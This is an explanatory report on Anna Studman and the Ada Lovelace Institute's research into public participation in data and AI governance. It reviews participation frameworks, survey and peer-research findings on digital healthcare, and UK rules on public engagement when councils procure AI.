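# Anna Studman on public participation in data and AI governance

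## Anna Studman's work and the main ways to involve the public

Anna Studman is a senior researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, founded the institute in 2018 and still funds it. Studman writes about digital healthcare and how local councils buy AI systems. Both subjects raise the question of public participation: whether the people affected by a decision should help make it, and how much say they should have.

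Studman's background is in journalism and research. According to her profile at the Ada Lovelace Institute, she was previously a senior health researcher and writer at the consumer group Which?, where she led investigations into health inequalities, helped shape the group's response to COVID-19 and co-ordinated its strategy on protecting consumers' data. The profile lists healthcare as her focus, though two of the three reports it features are about procurement, or how public bodies choose and buy goods, services or technology.

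Her role in those three reports varies. She was lead author of the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Access denied?* (2023), on how people in poverty fare with digital health services, with substantial contributions from Andrew Strait, Mai Stafford and Mavis Machirori. However, Kira Allman designed the research, so Studman should not get sole credit for the choice of method, which matters most for participation. Studman was also lead author of the institute's *Buying AI* (2024), a review of 16 pieces of guidance and legislation, with input from Hannah Claus, Machirori and Imogen Parker. Machirori and Studman (2024) followed it up with *Spending wisely*, for which they and their colleagues interviewed people involved in council procurement. Both names are on the title page, but the acknowledgements list Machirori as lead author and Studman and Parker as contributors.

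Statements in Studman's own name are rarer. In *Local government needs more support on AI procurement, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, National Technology News quoted her warning that AI systems "can severely damage public trust" if their results are discriminatory, harmful or ineffective. She also called procurement a vital opportunity for councils to question suppliers about their products' effects on society.

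None of this work is a general theory of participation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's fullest attempt at one is *Participatory data stewardship* (2021). Reema Patel was its lead author, and Studman is not among its named contributors.

### Why a public body might involve people

One reason to involve the public is that a health service or a council knows its users largely through its own records, which have gaps. The Ada Lovelace Institute said that *Access denied?* relied on interviewers from the communities under study because it hoped to capture experiences it had not known it needed to understand. In *Participatory data stewardship*, the institute warned that data which leaves people out can lead to decisions that discriminate against them, and it named migrants, transgender people and people with mental health conditions among those at risk. It therefore advised organisations to ask who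 is over- or under-represented in the data, who has a stake in the outcome and who will feel its effects most directly.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also discusses legitimacy, which it defines as the broad public support that allows an organisation to use data at all. One British scheme that lacked this support was General Practice Data for Planning and Research, which was meant to share the records that family doctors hold. Drawing on work by the Institute for Government, the Ada Lovelace Institute recounts that the organisers neither consulted the public properly nor sought meaningful consent. Millions of patients opted out and the scheme went on hold. In Toronto, the Google affiliate Sidewalk Labs and the public agency Waterfront Toronto offered residents a "civic data trust" to oversee data from a planned waterfront district. The two organisations had already gone into partnership by then,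 and many residents objected to the partnership itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks Waterfront Toronto could have asked the public about its expectations before entering the partnership.

Cases like these are good evidence that leaving people out is risky, but weaker evidence that participation would have saved either project, since a public that is asked early may say no. An early refusal would still be useful to a council about to sign a long contract.

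The remaining reason to involve the public is accountability. People who can see how a system works, and who have standing to question it, can hold its owner to account, but only if the owner has to answer. The Ada Lovelace Institute complains in *Public Participation & Research*, a page about its own programme, that policy professionals, governments and companies still hesitate to take the results of public participation seriously. It looks for partners who commit to responding.

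### How much power people get

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in an American planning journal. On the lower rungs of her ladder, an institution manipulates people or merely tells them what it has decided. On the higher rungs, it gives them a growing share of the decision. She wanted to distinguish real influence from what she called the "empty ritual of participation". The Ada Lovelace Institute drew on a later version that turned the ladder into a spectrum and, after analysing more than 100 case studies, adapted it into a five-level framework for data.

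| Level | What the organisation undertakes to do | What power people have |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tell people how it uses and governs their data | Knowledge, which they may use to object |
| Consult | Listen to concerns and hopes, and give feedback on them | A voice, with no hold on the result |
| Involve | Work with people so that their concerns show in the outcome | An advisory role, early enough to matter |
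| Collaborate | Negotiate trade-offs with them | Bargaining power over particular terms |
| Empower | Advise and assist while people decide | The decision itself |

The institute values the lower levels of participation more than Arnstein did. Arnstein dismissed consultation as tokenism because it didn't guarantee that anything would change. The institute replies that British courts have since developed a test for telling good consultation from bad, the Gunning Principles. These require an organisation to consult while its plans are still open, give people enough information to form a judgement, allow them enough time, and conscientiously take their answers into account. The institute also accepts that not every decision needs the highest level of participation, and that openness and consultation may be enough where a use of data already has settled public support.

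Its cases show how much the levels differ in practice. Helsinki and Amsterdam inform the public by publishing registers of the AI systems they use, so that any resident can carry out an "armchair audit". The institute itself wonders whether people without technical training can audit anything this way. In Manchester, a consortium led by the city council consulted the public on CityVerve, a project to put networked sensors around the city. About 1,000 people came to workshops, and art and performance reached a further 11,300. These figures don't show how much influence the public had, and critics of consultation point out that what people say often doesn't affect what designers do.

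Denmark went further. Until 2011 the Danish Board of Technology had a statutory duty to inform citizens and politicians about new technologies. At its consensus conferences, non-specialists heard from experts and then wrote a report that went straight to parliament. Panels on food irradiation and on genetic modification both advised against spending public money on the technology, and parliament endorsed their advice. Parliament could have rejected it, so this counts as involvement rather than a higher level of participation. Parliament later abolished the board by law.

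Collaboration has less of a track record. The method that best fits it is co-production, in which an organisation and the people it serves do the work together. The institute's example is a pilot by the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, to design a mental health databank with people aged 17 to 24 in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. In 2021 the pilot had no results, and the institute had found no data-sharing partnership that had successfully built public deliberation into its governance.

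Salus Coop, a health data cooperative founded in Barcelona in 2017, is a small-scale example of empowerment. Its members helped write the licence under which researchers may use their data. The licence allows only non-commercial health research, requires anonymised data and free access to the results, and lets members withdraw or change their terms at any time. Members have to put in time and knowledge, and people short of either tend to stay away, so giving participants more power can make them a less varied group.

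### Surveys, deliberation and peer research

The levels describe power, but a public body also has to choose a method, and the right one depends on what it wants to find out. *Buying AI* gives the example of a council considering sensors that predict which older residents are likely to fall. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that such a system might seem clearly beneficial when the council buys it but become a tool of over-surveillance once it is in people's homes.

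The council could use a survey to find out what share of residents would accept the sensors, and whether older people's views differ from their children's. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked a nationally representative sample in Britain about 17 uses of AI, from facial recognition to cancer risk assessment (details are on the Ada Lovelace Institute's participation page). Surveys take little effort from each respondent and are usually the cheapest way to hear from a large number of people. But respondents can answer only the questions researchers thought to ask, often about systems they have never encountered, and the percentages don't show why people answered as they did. A national sample can also include too few people from small groups to show their views, unless researchers make an effort to recruit them. In March 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025)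 stressed that it had taken care to include people with fewer digital skills, people on lower incomes and people from minoritised ethnic groups in its research.

Deliberation is suited instead to finding out on what conditions people would accept the sensors after hearing from care workers, engineers and each other. Members of the public learn about an issue, discuss it and reach conclusions together. Organisers may have to bring them back over weekends, weeks or even months, pay for their support and find experts who can explain a hard subject plainly. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that this is difficult to reconcile with the speed of technology policy, and that long meetings exclude people who cannot spare the time.

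Organisers have tried to get round both problems. Sciencewise, a government-funded programme of public dialogue, tested a rapid online format in 2017. The Royal Society of Arts paired its Citizens' Economic Council with outreach in deprived areas. Even a well-run deliberation can fail if the body that commissioned it does not act on the recommendations.

Neither method is very good at finding issues that nobody has thought of. The council might use peer research for this, in which people who share the participants' circumstances help set the questions and conduct the interviews. Older residents talking to their neighbours could learn who unplugs the sensor and why.

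The Ada Lovelace Institute used this method in *Access denied?*, and it took a great deal of work to reach a small number of people. The institute recruited six peer researchers through the APLE Collective, a national group of people with experience of poverty. It trained them in a series of workshops between March 2022 and January 2023, paid them for their time and covered their travel. The project produced 25 interviews with 26 people, about 21 hours of recordings. The report came out 18 months after the first workshop.

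Peer research typically reaches a limited range of people. The peer researchers invited friends, relatives, neighbours and colleagues, which put people at ease but kept the interviews within existing networks. Migrants and asylum seekers took part in some early workshops but had to drop out because of the project's timing and the demands on their lives. The institute calls the resulting lack of ethnic diversity "a serious limitation". It never intended the sample to represent the population, so a council could not use it to estimate how common any experience is.

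Power was uneven inside the project too. The peer researchers shaped the questions and did the interviews, but the institute's staff did the first analysis of the transcripts because they were hard to share without breaching confidentiality. The peer researchers then commented on the themes. On the institute's own scale, their role began as collaboration and ended closer to involvement.

### Two cases from the institute

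The Citizens' Biometrics Council is the institute's best-known use of deliberation. Biometrics are measurements of the body, such as a fingerprint or the geometry of a face, that a computer can use to identify someone. In 2020 the institute brought together 50 members of the British public to discuss the question "What is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of ..." Specialists contributed, including the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in the UK, and the Biometrics Commissioner. The members made 30 recommendations on policy, regulation and the development of the technology.

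The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that the council's work added to the Ryder Review, which documented how fragmented the rules on biometrics were, and that evidence from the council helped to inform and influence the UK's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill and the European Union's AI Act. The institute is describing its own success, though. It doesn't identify any provision in either text that the council changed, and many people lobbied over both.

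A firmer sign of influence came in 2023, when the Information Commissioner's Office reconvened the council to comment on its proposed guidance for companies that use biometrics. The regulator had not yet made its decision, so this was roughly what the first Gunning principle requires. But the regulator chose to do this, and a one-off council is consulted again only if someone in authority wants to hear from it. The Danish panels could rely on a board with a legal duty and a link to parliament.

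The Ada Lovelace Institute's more recent project, *Making good* (2025), started from the much wider subject of what communities across the UK understand by AI and the public good. In September 2025, amid reports that the government was preparing an AI bill, the institute announced three main lessons: good is what is joyful and is not just about technology, people's ideas of good are diverse, and a good society supports everyone.

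The lessons apply when officials are deciding what problem they have and whether technology is any part of the answer. They would not be enough for a council to choose between two suppliers. Residents who start from what makes life good may not think of technology first. Neither *Making good* nor the Citizens' Biometrics Council appears among the featured work on Studman's profile.

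## What surveys and peer research found

### National attitudes to AI

*Making good* started from what people value and let technology come up later, whereas in national surveys researchers describe a use of AI and ask people what they think of it. The main example here is *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), which the Ada Lovelace Institute produced with the Alan Turing Institute, a British centre for data science and AI. Researchers surveyed 3,513 people across the UK between 25 October and 24 November 2024. The participants belonged to a standing panel that the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) recruits at random, and 62% of those invited responded. Most answered online, but interviewers telephoned 222 people who did not use the internet or preferred to talk.

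*How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2023) reported a November 2022 survey of over 4,000 adults in Britain. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) then reviewed 30 studies, mostly British. People tended to welcome AI in science and parts of healthcare, worry about it making decisions that affected their lives, and want regulation. Only one of the studies reviewed involved peer research.

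Support for regulation appears to have grown since then. In the 2024 fieldwork, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. A right to appeal against AI decisions would reassure 65%. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) studied how attitudes to AI vary with political orientation, and NatCen reports that support for regulation is widespread across the political spectrum. But respondents could tick as many items as they liked, and ticking "laws and regulations" did not commit them to any particular law. The two waves also covered different people and slightly different territory, so the institute treats the rise as indicative only.

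*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a later poll that asked people to weigh regulation against its drawbacks. Of the 1,928 UK adults the institute polled in late 2025, 89% thought AI products should be held back until someone had proved them safe, "even if this slows things down". Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. These questions are better because they mention trade-offs, though few people are likely to defend unsafe products, and the statement about safety leaves open what would count as proof.

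In *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*, Oman describes a review of 320 pieces of evidence on public attitudes. Researchers who were positive about AI tended to find that the public was too, while critics of AI tended to find a worried public. The Ada Lovelace Institute campaigns for AI legislation and finds that people want it, so its findings may reflect the same tendency. However, it has published its questions and data, so others can check its work.

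Attitudes vary widely between uses of AI. The table gives the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 figures for six of the eight uses in the survey. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Saw it as beneficial | Were concerned about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| Large language models | 61% | 63% | 47% |
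| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |

The percentages for benefit and concern add up to more than 100% in most rows because the researchers asked about them separately and many people saw both. Fewer than one person in five had heard of AI in welfare assessment, so most answers were reactions to a short description. The reasons people chose are still useful. For welfare, 60% feared that officials would rely too heavily on the technology, and 60% doubted that it could account for individual differences. For robotic care assistants, 82% feared the loss of human contact, which is relevant to any council buying care technology.

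Answers also varied by ethnicity and income. Facial recognition in policing concerned 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, against 39% of the public. The full results are more mixed than the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), which described underrepresented groups as more concerned about AI and less convinced of its benefits. About 80% of Black and of Asian respondents saw large language models as beneficial, compared with 63% of the public, and people on low incomes were slightly less concerned about them than average. But for most of the technologies, people on low incomes were less likely to think the benefits outweighed their concerns, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, ethnicity and digital skills.

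The institute assessed nine survey providers to reach these groups. It wanted at least 380 respondents from each minoritised ethnic group it studied, but the panel it chose had only 353 Black members. The institute invited them all, and 198 took part. It also thinks it reached too few people with weak digital skills.

### What Cambridgeshire residents asked for

A council can know that 59% of people are concerned about AI in welfare without knowing what would ease their concern. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, asked local residents this sort of question in a public dialogue, which the research agency Hopkins Van Mil ran in two phases.

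In November 2025, 95 people from Cambridgeshire spent five days on an online platform. They watched introductory videos, noted their dealings with the council and responded to five invented cases, such as AI that takes notes for social workers or identifies people at risk of homelessness. Two days later, 29 of them met in Cambridge to discuss the issues in more depth. ai@cam published interim results as *Public dialogue on AI in local government* and used them to help set the criteria for funding six projects, each pairing university researchers with councils. In May 2026, 26 residents came back to question the project leads. The organisers included three who had previously taken part only online, to hear from more people who were less well-off, especially those with experience of social housing.

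The residents were cautiously optimistic but set conditions, which ai@cam's final report, *AI in Local Government* (2026), lists. They wanted councils to use AI only where there was a real need, and to check first whether existing software or a member of staff could do the job. A named person should answer for each system, and residents should be able to challenge its decisions and easily reach a human. Any savings should go back into services and staff. Councils should publish where they use AI, who supplies it and what has gone wrong, and have a plan to stop using any system that fails. Some residents wanted a charter that an incoming party could not rewrite. Some also wanted an independent regulator, although they had little faith in the existing ones for water and energy.

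When participants applied these conditions to real projects, they raised objections that a questionnaire might have missed. One project uses AI to predict which council homes will need repairs. Residents liked the idea of earlier repairs, but some said that their council already knew about faults and did nothing. "We're capable of raising problems ourselves, and we do, but then nothing happens," one said. Another project analyses nearly a decade of bids for social housing in the London borough of Camden. Participants pointed out that if the rules penalise people for refusing a home, some will accept an unsuitable one, which the data will then record as a successful choice.

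Some people changed their minds when they were given more information. Many residents assumed that all AI was like ChatGPT, with the same errors and heavy use of energy and water. They were surprised to learn that a tool for processing planning maps was small, built for one task and less likely to make things up. Some people who answer national surveys presumably make the same assumption without anyone there to correct it.

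The dialogue has its own weaknesses. The organisers recruited people to reflect the UK population broadly, but all of them lived in one county, and only 26 saw the projects. ai@cam also had an interest in the result, since it commissioned the dialogue and supports the projects. The residents had some influence over the funding criteria, but many wanted more work on everyday problems, such as trying to contact the council through its website. The projects were at an early stage when ai@cam published the final report in July 2026. The report records the residents' advice to the project leads, but it is too early to tell how much of it they will take.

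### How the peer research worked

*Access denied?* was about people who seldom appear in either kind of exercise. The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partner, the Health Foundation, a charity, wanted to know how people with experience of poverty and ongoing health problems got on with digital health services. For an earlier report, *A knotted pipeline*, the institute had interviewed people who plan and build such systems, and it now turned to patients.

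The institute considered several community groups before approaching the APLE Collective, whose members lived in different regions. Seventeen members were interested. Six became peer researchers and stayed throughout the fieldwork: two in Glasgow, two in Stoke-on-Trent, one in London and one in Teesside. All had experienced both poverty and a long-term health concern.

In the first three workshops, held in York, online and in Guildford, the peer researchers learned how to interview, take notes and observe, and worked with the institute's staff on the study's topics and questions. A fourth workshop covered consent, recording and keeping a journal. Staff often held the workshops alongside APLE's own meetings so that people would be somewhere familiar.

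The peer researchers also changed what the study was about. The institute had been interested in "data-driven systems", a term that includes algorithms patients never see. The group realised that interviewees might not recognise the term, and the peer researchers said that booking apps, online forms and text messages from the doctor affected them most. The study came to cover digital health services in general, so much of its evidence isn't specifically about AI.

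Between August and October 2022, the peer researchers interviewed people they knew, in person or by phone. Their guide covered the interviewee's background and local area, access to care, health records and the pandemic. Its instructions were to follow the conversation and not worry about asking every question. Interviews lasted 20 to 88 minutes. The interviewees were aged 25 to 77. One is listed as Asian Pakistani and nearly all the others as white, British or Scottish.

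Two of the institute's researchers then grouped recurring topics in the transcripts into themes, which they took back to the peer researchers in online workshops in January and May 2023.

### What people said about digital healthcare

Many interviewees felt that no one had consulted them before introducing digital services. One said the COVID-19 contact-tracing app had been "snuck on my phone, without my permission". A peer researcher thought officials had rushed services out in an emergency and never checked afterwards how they worked for different patients.

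Online forms particularly frustrated people with complicated needs. One interviewee who could not get to see a doctor had twice filled in an e-consult, a form for describing a health problem to the surgery. Both times the form ended with advice to see a doctor. Others could not find an option that fitted them, or did not always have money for mobile data. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that people with several jobs, caring duties, chronic pain or fatigue have little energy left for a system that keeps sending them back to where they started.

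People also missed having a doctor who knew them. One said that good doctoring meant knowing whether a patient lived in a damp house, which is hard to pick up through an app. Another described a doctor who diagnosed scabies from photographs sent on WhatsApp. The interviewee was sure the diagnosis was wrong because they had touched the patient's hands and hadn't caught anything.

Some people had good experiences. A full-time worker preferred phone appointments, another person was delighted to order repeat prescriptions online, and apps helped some people with limited mobility or anxiety about visiting the surgery. But a service that works very well for ordering prescriptions can still be useless to someone with several illnesses and no clear diagnosis.

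Access to digital services often depended on where people lived. One interviewee could not join a trial of a sleep app because of their postcode. Another had the NHS App but could not use it to book appointments because their surgery had not signed up to that function. A third praised a local housing department for giving some families iPads and a year's free internet. The institute worries that digital healthcare will repeat the "inverse care law", under which people who most need care are the least likely to get it. It later studied the importance of place in its broader work on AI. O'Keeffe (2025, *Making good*) believes this project is the first study of how place and community affect people's expectations of AI.

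The most difficult disagreement was over health records, and individual interviewees were often torn. They were tired of repeating their history to every new professional, which could be traumatic, and wanted clinicians to have their records at hand. One had gained weight while concentrating on recovery from addiction. Their records showed the weight but not the addiction, because they had never gone through services for it, so they got reminders about their weight and no help. Interviewees also feared that private companies, insurers or benefits officials might see their data.

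These wishes are compatible in principle, if access depends on who is asking and why. One interviewee said that access to medical records should be "very specific". In practice, joining up records can spare a patient from repeating a painful story, but it also puts more of that story in one place, where a leak or a change of policy could expose it. The institute calls this a delicate balance and leaves it for further research. The distrust extends beyond its interviewees. In the 2024 survey, 83% of people were concerned about public bodies sharing their data with private companies to train AI.

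### What a small study can establish

*Access denied?* was not meant to be representative, but for some purposes this hardly matters. A designer needs only one clear account of the e-consult loop to learn that the fault may exist and where to look for it.

A survey could easily miss the e-consult loop. DSIT, the government department responsible for science and technology, found in its 2025/2026 public engagement survey that 82% of adults who used government digital services had a positive experience. About half had no problems, and the most common complaint, from 16%, was that the process took too long. Someone stuck in the loop might well choose that answer. A designer who saw only the percentage might make the form quicker to fill in, but patients would still get stuck.

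But the interviews don't show whether the loop catches one patient in five or one in 500, so a health service can't use them to decide how much to spend on fixing it. They also can't show that poverty was the cause, because the peer researchers did not interview better-off patients for comparison, and those patients wait on hold to the surgery too. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that some of these frustrations are widespread but says, plausibly, that they can affect people more when they are poor or have several conditions. Its stronger claim, that inflexible services are "widening the health gap" for some people, would need evidence on how different groups' health or access changed over time. The institute's 2021 survey, *The data divide*, gives partial support, since it found that people in the poorest households and those most clinically vulnerable were more likely to face barriers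 to digital healthcare.

The way the peer researchers asked questions may also have affected the answers. Following a script, they told interviewees that the project was about how data-driven systems affect inequalities. They also asked about times when interviewees had to wait but thought they should have been a priority, which invites a complaint. Friends who interview friends may also share the same grievances. Interviewees praised apps and online prescriptions, which suggests that they did not simply say what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, but this doesn't remove the problem.

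Interviews are also better evidence of what people believe than of whether they are right. One person thought that each of 42 NHS boards had a place for private enterprises. An official who wants to understand distrust of data sharing needs to know that patients hold such beliefs, accurate or not.

The two methods are most useful together. The 2024 survey showed that people on low incomes were less convinced by AI, but the institute could only suggest reasons. *Access denied?* offers some possible ones: the cost of getting online, fear that data will affect benefits, and experience of inflexible systems. A later survey could list these as possible answers and measure how common each is. The institute has already cited *Access denied?* to explain why the 2024 survey included extra people on low incomes.

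### What the institute asks of designers and officials

The institute asks designers to build services that support the relationship between doctor and patient, and to keep a non-digital route for anyone who needs it. It also asks them to find out who isn't using the NHS App and why, and to let users report problems through the app. It recommends automating routine administration first, which could free clinicians' time for patients. The case for a non-digital route is strong even with this small sample, since some people could not afford to be online and others gave up when they could not speak to a person.

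The institute wants officials to involve the public very early in developing a service and to decide in advance how they will measure its effect on health inequalities, with marginalised groups taking part in the assessment. Once the service is running, officials should monitor who uses it and how different groups fare. The institute also wants long-term funding for councils to provide devices, data plans and training. The interviews show why someone might need this support, but officials would need survey data or local records to decide how much to buy and where.

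The proposal to require public engagement and citizen advisory groups for public-sector data projects came from the Institute for Government. In the January 2023 workshop, the peer researchers had responded well to related ideas from the Institute's work, such as telling patients more about how their data is used.

The institute also wants officials to justify a digital service as the best solution before they commission it, while they are defining the problem and deciding what they need. Nearly three years later, a Cambridgeshire resident asked for the same justification of the social housing project, questioning why it needed AI for something a filtered website search could do.

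## What British rules say about public engagement when councils buy AI

### Why the purchase matters

Councils buy most of their AI from private companies, so residents who want a council to justify an AI system need to contact it before it signs a contract. These companies often have a legal duty to their shareholders and less incentive than a council to consider the public. Until it signs, the council can ask how the system works, demand changes or decide not to buy it. Afterwards, its options depend largely on the terms it agreed.

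In October 2024, Studman asked whether procurement could "be a lever for achieving societal benefit" from AI. In her Ada Lovelace Institute slides, *Procuring AI that works for people and society* (2024), she called local government an interesting case because people expect councils to provide many services directly while facing "huge resource pressures".

*Buying AI* describes how North Tyneside Council used a system for checking benefit claims that wrongly marked some low-risk claims as high-risk, and later stopped using it. It also reports that Hackney Council dropped its Early Help Profiling System, which "did not deliver expected benefits". The Ada Lovelace Institute blames poor data and poor algorithm design for harms of this kind. Residents could have asked what would happen to someone either system wrongly flagged, even though they could not have debugged it.

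### Fifty terms for a good outcome

Studman and her colleagues chose the 16 documents for *Buying AI* with help from people who work in procurement. They listed every term that described a benefit to society or a way of securing one, more than 50 in all, and grouped the terms under five themes: inequalities and fairness, transparency, public engagement (the paper's term for public participation), public benefit and social value, and impact assessments. They then compared how the documents covered each theme.

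Fourteen of the terms related to fairness and eight to transparency. Lawyers and engineers have reasons to use different words, but using one word for several duties can mislead buyers. Under the Public Sector Equality Duty, public bodies must consider how their decisions affect equality between groups, such as disabled and non-disabled people. Data protection law requires organisations to handle personal data fairly. A supplier who calls a product fair may only mean that it passed a statistical test. A buyer who accepts that assurance could think they have met all three requirements.

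South Wales Police used live facial recognition on crowds and relied on the manufacturer's assessment that the system was fair. The force could not check the system for racial or sex bias because the manufacturer had not released the data used to train it. The Court of Appeal held that the force had failed to comply with the equality duty, which a public body cannot delegate to its supplier.

A review of documents can't show how buyers behave, and an experienced procurement officer may know which guidance to ignore. But councils seem to recognise the problem. The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils, was "broadly supportive" of the findings, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities being left without adequate support to procure AI*.

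### When a council has to consult

None of the passages on engagement that the institute quotes requires a council to involve the public before it buys AI. The Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012 comes closest. Social value means the economic, social and environmental benefit of a purchase. The UK Government's *PPN 002 Guide to using the Social Value Model* explains that public authorities in England and Wales must consider how a purchase of services might improve the wellbeing of their area, how the buying process could help, and whether to consult anyone about this. A council can therefore comply with the Act if it considers consulting but decides against it.

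The Act also leaves out many purchases. *PPN 003* (UK Government, 2025), a policy note for central government bodies, sets out its limits. The Act applies only to the early stages of buying services above a certain value, and an authority doesn't have to consider consulting if a purchase is urgent. The Act doesn't cover orders under a framework, which is a standing agreement with approved suppliers. Frameworks are a common way to buy AI, and the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) for public bodies lists several. The authority that set up the framework had to consider consulting, but it may have done so years earlier and for a different area. The Act doesn't require anyone to record their reasoning, so residents may be unable to find out why they weren't consulted.

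Councils have a separate duty to seek "best value", which applies to purchases of any size and throughout the process. In the note's table comparing the two duties, the entry on whether councils must consult under best value is "Yes, end user". But the entry for the Social Value Act is also "yes", even though the Act only requires councils to consider consulting, so the table doesn't show how binding either duty is.

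Equality law gives a more practical reason to talk to people. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which oversees the equality duty, advises public bodies to understand service users' needs before they design and commission a service, and says this will often involve engaging with existing or potential users. A council that has never spoken to disabled residents would struggle to show that it had properly considered them. However, the duty covers protected characteristics such as age, disability and race, but not poverty, so it would cover many of the people interviewed for *Access denied?* because of their health and not their income.

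In many of the other documents, engagement comes after a system is in use. The Commission suggests contracts could require surveys of people who do and don't use the service, and a procedure for complaints about discrimination. The previous government's 2023 White Paper on AI regulation called for ways to contest harmful decisions. Councils need both, because some faults appear only in use. But by then the council has paid for the system, and residents are more likely to influence how it works than whether the council has it.

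One exception is guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which recommends "participatory design", including citizens' juries and focus groups, to identify risks to fairness. The institute quotes it in an appendix but does not discuss it in its main findings on engagement, so existing guidance looks slightly weaker than it is.

Buyers get little guidance on how to consult the public. Under both the 2012 and 2025 versions of the Cabinet Office's note on the Social Value Act, consultations should be "digital by default", but buyers should also think about people unfamiliar with modern IT. Someone who can't afford mobile data is unlikely to answer an online consultation about replacing a telephone service.

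### The "back office" problem

The Cabinet Office's 2012 note described consultation as particularly relevant to services that citizens receive directly, and perhaps less relevant to "back office" services, a term it did not define. The distinction makes sense for payroll software, but the institute points out that AI the public never sees can still affect decisions about them, as with a tool that summarises case notes in social services.

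Suppose a social worker writes that a mother missed two appointments and that her bus route had closed. The tool's summary mentions the missed appointments but not the bus route. A manager who reads only the summary may conclude that she is avoiding the council and increase the council's involvement with the family. The mother has never used the tool and may not know it exists, so she has no reason to ask for a correction.

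Contact with the public is therefore a poor test of whether to consult. A better test would be whether the system's output could change a decision about someone. A council that used this test would talk to families and social workers before buying the summarising tool. Those families and social workers would not need technical training to contribute, just as the Cambridgeshire residents did not.

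The Equality and Human Rights Commission's guidance has a similar weakness. The Commission accepts that monitoring by the supplier may not be worthwhile for contracts that are cheap or involve little contact with the public, and a contract for a summarising tool could meet both conditions. But the Commission suggests alternatives for such contracts, including consulting service users or trade unions.

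In its 2025 note, the UK Government dropped the sentence about back-office services but kept the one about services delivered directly to citizens. It also stated that the update did not change policy. A buyer could reasonably continue to distinguish between the two kinds of service.

### AI that arrives in an update

Most of these rules take effect when a council buys something. But suppliers also add AI to software that councils already have, and the institute describes such features as "slipstreamed" into existing systems. Its example is Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that runs on a foundation model, which is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that other products are built on. A council may have bought its office software to write letters, and after an update staff can also use it to summarise a family's file. Nobody has written a business case or questioned the supplier,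 and the council has had no reason under the Social Value Act to think about consulting.

The council's equality duty continues throughout the life of a contract, and data protection law requires an assessment when a use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. But someone has to notice the new feature before the council can act on these duties. The institute therefore recommends an audit of AI across the whole council, based on earlier government advice to keep a central record of where AI is used, what it is for and how staff check it. Managers would then know what AI the council has, but residents would find out only if the council published the record.

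The UK Government has since acknowledged part of the problem. Its *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* warns that AI is increasingly common in "non-AI" services and suggests that buyers may wish to make suppliers declare it. A declaration made during bidding won't cover a feature added two years later unless the contract requires the supplier to update the declaration. The government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) advises buyers to update suppliers' answers when models or data change significantly. That helps with new contracts, but a single council has little power over a global company that updates the same product for thousands of customers. In its response to *Buying AI*, the LGA called for more competition so that a handful of global companies do not dominate the market further.

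### How much procurement can do

The institute wants central government to merge overlapping guidance, agree on definitions and make clear which steps are compulsory. It also proposes training for council staff, and measures of success that a council would set before buying a system and check once it is running. A standard algorithmic impact assessment, which the Crown Commercial Service could pilot, would help councils identify risks early and raise them with the supplier. *Spending wisely* later also proposed a national taskforce.

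The institute asks for guidance on how and when to involve the public and frontline staff, including when this should be a priority. It is right that councils need this guidance, but it offers no criteria of its own. *Buying AI* shows procurement officers that the back-office distinction is unreliable without giving them an alternative.

The institute argues that social value should include the effects of the technology itself. Suppliers often meet their social value commitments with work placements, school talks or donations, which need not relate to the product. The proposal would also change what councils consult residents about. At present, a council could ask which community project a supplier should fund without mentioning the AI.

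Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor at Bristol, doubts that buyers can carry so much responsibility. He argues this in the University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, a response to the 2023 White Paper. In the White Paper, the government planned no new AI regulator and expected public buyers to procure AI responsibly. He wrote the response before *Buying AI* came out, but his argument applies to any plan that relies on procurement.

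He argues that public buyers lack digital skills and that hiring consultants creates further risks. Buyers also have a conflict of interest, because they want the systems they are supposed to police. A council that needs AI to save money has a reason to accept a weak answer about bias. Contracts are also a poor tool for regulation. Buyers find it hard to write precise requirements for complex technology, and procurement rules limit how prescriptive they can be. There is no accepted way to measure qualities such as explainability, and if buyers rely on industry standards instead, companies end up writing the rules.

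Sanchez-Graells proposes an independent authority to certify standards and license AI before public bodies use it. The LGA also worries about leaving checks to industry. In *DSIT Consultation*, its response to government plans for a self-assessment tool called AI Management Essentials, it objected that self-assessment "undermines trust" and asked for more rigorous evaluation, particularly of high-risk uses.

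The institute already accepts much of this. *Buying AI* warns that suppliers know far more than councils, and argues that impact assessments must be backed by regulation to make suppliers act when something goes wrong. Studman told National Technology News that the research showed a need for "enforceable redress". The institute could add that councils are buying AI now and can't wait for a new authority. Even with a licensing system, a council might have to assess how an AI system affects its own residents, given the ruling against South Wales Police.

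Sanchez-Graells could reply that the same ruling shows how weak buyers are. The police did not get the data they needed, and the court intervened only after officers had used the system on crowds. Consulting residents also doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the council chooses whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

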